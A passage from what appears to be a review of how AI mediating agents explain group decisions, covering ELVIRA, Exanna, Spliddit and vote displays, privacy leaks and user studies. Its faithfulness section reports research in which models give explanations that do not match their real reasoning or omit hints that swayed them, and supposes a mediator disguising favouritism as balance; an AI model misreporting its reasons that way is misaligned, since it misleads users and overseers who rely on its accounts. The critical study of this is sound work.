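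One of their examples is a shared taxi that drops a woman off before a man, who pays 25 dollars. The service could tell him any of several things:

- Her stop is on his way and adds only 5 minutes to his trip.
- Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers.
- She is paying 30 dollars.
- Sharing saves him 10 dollars.
- She teaches at eight and would be late.

Together, the first two reasons support calling the chosen order fair, because it delays people less. The price comparison might please him, but it could make her envious if she heard it. The last reason is probably the most persuasive, but giving it would reveal to a stranger where she has to be at eight o'clock. The 10-dollar saving is a reason to share a taxi, but it does not explain why she gets out first.

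Kraus and colleagues suggest generating possible explanations and then using a model of the listener to pick the one that will satisfy the listener most. They assume that every candidate is true, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. A service that learned from satisfaction ratings might mention the 10 dollars every time, even when something else determined the route. The agent should first restrict the candidates to reasons that affected the decision, and only then consider what the listener would like to hear.

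#### How "Bob objected" leaks

Suppose only Bob had wanted to keep E out, and Alice asks why E can't see the photo. If the agent answers "Bob objected", she learns that Bob didn't want E to see it, and E may find out too. Leaving out his name does little to protect him, because "Somebody objected" narrows it down to Bob and Charlie, and Alice can ask Charlie. If the photo showed just Alice and Bob, she would know at once that it was Bob. Giving no reason can be just as revealing if the agent gives reasons only when nobody has objected, so it needs to respond the same way whether or not somebody has.

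Explaining the rule itself can also reveal private information. Charlie might ask why D can see the photo when his own ⟨3, 4⟩ would have excluded D. The accurate answer is that the compromise accepts friendships with a closeness of 3, and one link between Charlie and D has a closeness of only 3. Charlie is connected to D through Bob and knows that he and Bob are close. He can work out that Bob's friendship with D is the weaker one, which Bob may not want anyone to know.

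ELVIRA's templates don't try to prevent this. Their opening sentences give each friend's requested policy by name. This is also one of the few parts of the explanation that Alice could verify, so if the agent concealed the others' wishes, she would have to take more on trust.

The agent can reduce the conflict by describing the decision from the listener's side. It can tell Alice whom she will reach and whom she will not, and that everyone's wishes counted equally, without saying who wanted what. If she wants to know more, it can ask Bob which of his reasons he is willing to share. In a similar case involving a school timetable, Kraus and colleagues ask whether a teacher given an inconvenient hour should learn that a colleague can't work then, and whether it matters if the two are friends. Among friends, the people concerned can answer such questions themselves.

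Explaining a decision can also give the listener an advantage in the next dispute. If Alice learns that Charlie gives way whenever the audience is small enough, she can start by asking for more than she wants. Orner et al. (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that explanation methods made for cooperative settings do not address competition or "cheap talk" (non-binding statements). They design explanations for games that mix shared and opposing interests, such as the board game Diplomacy. ELVIRA assumes that everyone cooperates, which makes this problem easy to overlook.

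### Exanna: choosing reasons by people's values

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes an agent, Exanna, that uses values to decide which reasons to give. Exanna learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". To explain an action, it collects the conditions from the rules that led to it, deletes every private condition that is unconnected to any value of the speaker or the listener, and sends the rest.

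In one example, Bella, an employee, comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic. The risk of infection there is low, and she hates masks because they give her eczema. She and her colleague both value health, so she gives only the low risk as her reason. The colleague's agent adds this to its information, decides what it would have done in her place, and accepts her reason if it would have done the same.

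The example depends on how the designer classifies each fact. Exanna treats Bella's dislike of masks as a preference, which goes with the value of freedom. But eczema is a health problem, and if the designer had linked it to health, the same procedure would have revealed it. The method selects reasons that are relevant to people's values, whether or not those reasons are sensitive. Suppose Charlie, who puts security first, told his employer he was ill and wants to keep E out because E knows the employer. That reason is tied to Charlie's most important value, so Exanna would pass it on. Tzeng and colleagues recognise that the model has no penalty for losing privacy, and propose adding one.

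#### The simulation

Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents that moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided whether to wear a mask when they met another agent. Half valued only health and half only freedom. Each of the ten runs lasted 30,000 steps. The researchers compared Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and agents that shared all the conditions in their rules.

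| | Share everything | Share the rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that listeners accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

"Social experience" combines an agent's own payoff with the reactions of others. Exanna's advantages are statistically significant, except that its greater deviation from its goals is not significant when compared with agents that shared everything. Tzeng and colleagues call the improvement in acceptance large, but it is two percentage points. The paper reports identical effect sizes for acceptance and social experience, which looks like a copying error.

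The 25 per cent figure for privacy is about what the set-up would produce by itself. The private facts are mainly an agent's belief about the risk, which relates to health, and its preference about masks, which relates to freedom. Exanna can hide one of these facts when two agents share a value, but neither when their values differ, because both facts then matter to somebody. About half of all pairs share a value, so on average it should hide about a quarter of the facts. Among friends with four or ten values each, most facts would be relevant to somebody, so the filter would probably remove much less.

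It is also unclear how much the selected reasons improved social experience. Exanna's agents at first received more negative reactions than the other agents, then learned to give up their own goals more often. Some of the better reactions may therefore be due to their actions rather than their explanations. The simulated listeners also knew one another's values and accepted a reason whenever their own rules agreed with the action. People can be harder to convince, or may accept a reason out of politeness.

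A mediating agent should copy one safeguard from Exanna. Exanna can leave out a reason, but every reason it gives is a condition in a rule that supported the action. It could not tell Alice that E's exclusion protects Bob if Bob's interests had not affected the decision.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. ELVIRA's templates have an advantage here because the program fills them from the calculation that selected the audience. The wording can still be inaccurate, as the claim that everyone gives up the same amount showed. But anyone with access to the record can trace a sentence back to the number or rule behind it and find the mistake.

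A language model could write Alice a much more natural explanation and answer her follow-up questions. But if the model is given only the result, or made the decision itself, nothing ensures that its explanation describes the real causes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic showed this on a small scale in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

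The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. A mediator with the same weakness might side with Alice because she wrote first, then present the result as a balance of everyone's interests.

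Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each feature. Further training improved their reports, even about decisions that the training had not covered. These choices are closer to choosing an audience than addition is. Newer models may describe their decisions better than all these older ones, but a designer would have to test that for the specific model and kind of decision.

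It is safer for a mediating agent to have a conventional program make the decision and a language model put the program's record of it into words. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) uses a similar pairing to give contrastive explanations for software that solves optimisation problems. The model can still add a reason that is not in the record, or soften one that is. The agent should therefore link each sentence to the entry it came from and delete sentences that have no link. These links would also expose template wording that goes beyond what its entry supports.

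When a language model makes the decision, a designer can test its explanation by removing a stated cause and running the decision again. Suppose the explanation is that E was excluded because Charlie worries that E passes photos on. If E is still excluded after the designer removes that worry, the worry may not have been the cause. The designer has to repeat the test many times because a model can give different answers to the same input. The test can also reject a true reason. If Bob and Charlie each gave a sufficient reason for excluding E, removing just one won't change the decision, so the designer would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

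## What explanations do to the people who receive them

Alice can find a faithful explanation confusing or an unfaithful one convincing, so only experiments with people can show how they react to explanations. Most of these experiments ask participants how fair or satisfying they found a decision, or whether they would accept it.

### ELVIRA's explanations compared with none

Mosca and Such tested ELVIRA's templates on 64 people. Each participant saw three photos with short descriptions and imagined being one of the people in them. They chose an audience, from nobody to the general public, and the software generated the wishes of two other people so that there was always a conflict. Participants then rated three messages about ELVIRA's recommendation. In one, the recommendation was only described as the best compromise, and the other two added either the general or the contrastive explanation.

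Across the 192 conflicts, both explanations scored significantly higher than the bare announcement on all eight questions of a satisfaction scale. The two explanations did not differ significantly overall. Several questions asked whether the message described in enough detail how the tool worked, which a message without reasons was unlikely to do. People liked getting reasons, but nobody tested whether they understood the decision any better. They also could not discover that a claim such as "everyone gives up the same amount" was wrong, because the other two people did not exist.

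The study only weakly supports ELVIRA's practice of giving contrastive explanations mainly to people who did not get their wish. Ratings tended to favor this practice, but in the 71 conflicts where people got their wish, only one of the eight questions showed a significant difference (p = 0.034). In the other 121 conflicts, the difference on that question was not quite significant (p = 0.057). With 16 comparisons, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. Miller's argument for contrastive explanations may still be right.

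### ELVIRA compared with other systems

In a second study, 335 people each used either ELVIRA or one of the three simpler rules from the simulations. They judged six conflicts, again with invented companions, and rated how likely they and those companions would be to accept each recommendation. The table gives the effect sizes, with positive numbers meaning ELVIRA did better.

| ELVIRA compared with | "I would accept" | "The others would accept" |
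|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Uploader decides | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Values only | not significant | not significant |

These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. An effect of 0.18 between groups of 85 and 82 people would normally have a p-value of about 0.25, which is far from significant. The tests therefore probably counted each person's six ratings as separate observations, which makes p-values too low because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

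The study did not establish that participants as a whole accepted ELVIRA's recommendations more readily than the value-only rule's. Mosca and Such still conclude that ELVIRA outperformed all the other systems, citing groups in which it also beat the value-only rule on acceptance, including people over 40 and people who had been through such a conflict as co-owners. But comparing enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance, and several of the differences they cite had p-values above 0.05.

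The systems also differed both in what they recommended and in whether they explained it, since only ELVIRA gave explanations. Yet people accepted the value-only rule's recommendations about as often as ELVIRA's. ELVIRA's explanations may have done little for acceptance, or they may have made up for less popular recommendations. To find out, researchers would have to present each system's recommendations both with and without an explanation. People were clearly more satisfied with ELVIRA's messages, but this mostly repeats the first study's finding that people prefer some reasons to none.

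Participants also wrote down why they would accept or reject a recommendation, which produced 1,945 usable comments. They most often mentioned what the photo showed and what might happen if it spread. ELVIRA's score accounts for these factors only indirectly, through the audience each person asks for. One participant objected that the people in a picture were asleep and could not have agreed to it.

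People who used ELVIRA wrote more about fairness and other people's wishes, while users of the other systems more often wondered whether anyone had asked for consent. Mosca and Such think ELVIRA nudged people towards respecting each other, though they treat the comments as exploratory. A simpler explanation is that ELVIRA's message lists what each of the others wanted. If so, a plain list of wishes might work as well as the sentences about values.

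In both studies, accepting a recommendation had no consequences for participants, because none of their own pictures went online and they didn't have to deal with Bob afterwards. The results are evidence of how people first react to a message, and real friends might react differently.

### Real groups with something to divide

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) studied groups that used Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit according to mathematical definitions of fairness. In their first study, 55 people divided real snacks, real credit for a game, or the rent or chores of an imaginary flat. On a scale from 1 to 7, 30 per cent rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's division that low.

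Participants often complained about things the mathematics left out. Many wanted everyone to get the same amount, even if their tastes differed. Some would have yielded to a person with a stronger reason, but the website didn't let them. Others had trouble turning their preferences into numbers, or entered false numbers to get what they wanted.

In the second study, 103 people divided and then did real chores in a laboratory kitchen, such as washing dishes and sorting rubbish. Some groups used Spliddit and others talked for up to ten minutes. People rated their own share at 6.0 on average after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit. They also considered the group's division much fairer after a discussion.

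This difference is far larger than any in the ELVIRA studies, but it depended on who was judging. People who described themselves as influential in groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group, while less influential people rated the two methods about the same. One participant said that taking the lead had let them pick the tasks they wanted. Another, who kept quiet while the others chose, ended up with the dishes. About a quarter of the participants in the discussion groups assumed that the others, having volunteered or agreed, were content. A mediator that relied on the same assumption would overlook Charlie's discontent if he had given in to avoid an argument.

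Discussion lets people learn what the others want, hear why, and influence the result. Any of these could explain the higher ratings.

### Seeing the reasons and changing the result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of explaining a result from the effect of letting people change it. In 23 groups, 71 people used Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. They rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, after an explanation, and again after a chance to change it. The explanation described Spliddit's rule and then showed a table of how many points everyone had given each item and who had received it.

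For goods, Spliddit looks for the division with the highest product of people's points. Suppose it has to choose between these two invented divisions:

| Division | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 20 | 72,000 |
| Second | 40 | 40 | 40 | 64,000 |

Spliddit would choose the first. Charlie might be satisfied with it until he sees in the table that the others got three times as many points. In interviews, 30 participants objected to uneven totals like these, and some lowered their ratings even though they had got more than the others. One said he would rather have a smaller gap between people, even if it meant fewer points overall.

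The table raised other people's ratings. One participant felt sorry for a man who received two items she did not want, until she saw how highly he had valued them. The description of the rule had less effect. Participants said it helped them understand the table but did not by itself make them trust the program or see the result as fair.

The information changed ratings in both directions, which is reassuring because it means people were using it to judge the result. But it also led twelve people to conclude that any unfairness was the participants' own fault for entering the wrong numbers. That was hard on those who had spread their points over many items without knowing that others would put all of theirs on one or two. The scores also made some people reluctant to change the division. In one group, a participant wanted to give their only item to somebody who valued it more, but a third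 person pointed out how far this would lower the giver's total, and the group left the division as it was.

After they had the chance to change the division, all the groups considered it fair, although only 22 per cent had changed it. Seventeen participants said they had looked for a better division and realised that there might not be one. Others credited the conversation, including one who learned that somebody wanted a particular item for a flight and thought she should obviously have it.

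Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to control over the outcome, but their design cannot separate the effect of control from that of discussion, because groups got both in the same step. Every group also went through the steps in the same order, so ratings might have risen because people had spent longer together or had just agreed in front of each other. A further experiment could let some groups discuss the outcome without changing it and others change it without discussion.

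The three friends need control before Alice posts the photo. The agent could let each of them add or remove viewers and immediately see who else each change would affect. It should probably leave out the scores, since a score can make a generous offer look like a mistake.

### Explained votes and group recommendations

Explanations may matter most to people who lose. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) reports experiments on ranked voting with more than 600 people. A program generated some of the explanations from properties that theorists consider desirable in a voting rule, and crowd workers wrote others. Explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred candidate. The program's explanations did about as well as the crowd workers'.

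In *Evaluating Explainable Social Choice-Based Aggregation Strategies for Group Recommendation*, Barile and colleagues (2023) report two studies in which they added explanations to group recommendations, describing the rule used to combine members' preferences. The explanations did not improve people's satisfaction or their impressions of fairness and consensus, but the choice of rule did make a difference.

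The two results are compatible if describing a rule is less convincing than giving reasons why its result is good. In Lee and colleagues' study, the description of Spliddit's rule likewise had little effect until participants saw the table. Telling Alice that the agent "maximises the total score" is therefore unlikely to make her find the result any fairer.

### A display of other people's experiences

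An explanation can also consist of what the other people said. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 people in the United States and three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Independently of this, about half saw a visual display of other participants' views after voting on each proposal.

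The display showed each interviewed person as a small figure, placed according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They could read about each person's life and hear recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Everybody then learned that the vote had gone against them. The researchers arranged this to find out whether people accept a fair process when they lose.

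The table shows how much each part changed people's answers, in standard deviations. Each column compares people who had only that part with people who had neither.

| | Display only | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group decided | +0.77 | not significant |
| Trusted the outcome | +0.71 | not significant |
| Willing to comply | +0.34 (p = 0.06) | not significant |
| Felt heard | +0.29 (p = 0.06) | +0.51 |
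| Felt they had learned about the topic | +0.93 | +0.47 |
| Changed their support for the policies | not significant | not significant |

The display had a large effect on trust without changing people's minds about the policies. This is encouraging for a mediating agent, which needs Alice to accept a smaller audience rather than to prefer it. The display also increased respect for the other participants, but not willingness to talk to them.

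However, the display's effect on trust was 0.53 lower among people who had already given an interview, leaving only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took the defeat harder. Friends who have told an agent their reasons are in a similar position, so the display may not help them as much as it helped people who had only voted.

The comparison also cannot show which part of the display mattered. Participants who did not see the display were told little more than the result and that a majority had voted for it. A vote count alone might have produced some of the same trust, since several of these participants asked for figures or reasons.

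The greatest difficulty is that the researchers arranged the defeat. Votes had no influence on the result, because the software told each participant that the opposite of what they wanted had won. The researchers also selected the profiles so that the average support displayed matched the announced result. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real" until hearing their own recording convinced them that the display showed real people, which it did, although the balance of opinion was artificial. Arranging the defeat was a reasonable way to study losing, and it also accidentally showed that a well-made display can increase trust in a vote that never took place.

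### Telling a good sign from mere persuasion

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may not perceive a process as fair even when it is fair by some objective standard. The arranged vote is an example of the opposite error, in which people perceive an unfair process as fair. The charity facilitators may be another example, since participants praised them for including everybody although participation stayed as uneven as before. An agent's designers cannot tell from ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction whether a process is fair.

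An explanation can properly change somebody's mind. If Alice accepts a smaller audience for the photo because she learns that Charlie could lose his job over it, the explanation has worked as it should. The reason is true, it affected the decision, and it would not support the wider audience she first wanted. By contrast, "this is the best compromise" could accompany any recommendation. If a sentence increases acceptance just as much when a researcher attaches it to a recommendation for a different audience, it is only persuading people.

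Researchers could measure this by including some recommendations they know are flawed. In half the conflicts, chosen at random, they would give the agent false information about one person's wishes, for example that Charlie is happy for D to see the photo. The agent would then explain its recommendation as usual. A useful explanation should make people more likely to accept the sound recommendations and less likely to accept the flawed ones. The table gives invented results for two explanations.

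| | Accept sound recommendations | Accept flawed recommendations | Average acceptance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 80% | 72% | 76% | 8 points |
| Explanation B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 points |

A would look better in a study that measured only acceptance, although it leaves people slightly worse at recognising mistakes. B lowers average acceptance but is much more useful. It might read, "You said you didn't mind D seeing this", which Charlie could correct at once. None of the experiments described here included such a comparison, so we can't tell whether their explanations work like A or like B.

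The same method would test whether control over the outcome helps people find mistakes. Researchers could give some groups a clearly worse division than Spliddit's. If those groups changed their division more often than the other groups did, control would be helping them find mistakes. If they left it alone and still rated it as fair, control would only be making them feel better.

Planted errors work only if somebody in the group can recognise them. Charlie knows whether he minds D seeing the photo, but he can't tell whether multiplying utility by a value score was a sensible way to combine them. For faults of that kind, researchers could test whether people can predict what the agent will recommend. They might ask Alice what it would recommend if Bob changed his mind about E, then run the agent to check her answer. If an explanation makes her more satisfied but no better at predicting its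 recommendations, she has probably not learned how it decides.

Any such experiment should use real friends and their own photos, and the agent should not share a photo until the researchers have revealed the planted errors. The researchers could ask the friends again a few weeks later whether they accept the decision, once they have seen how people reacted to the photo and discussed it without the agent. Acceptance that lasts until then is better evidence than an immediate rating, though people also get used to decisions they can no longer change.
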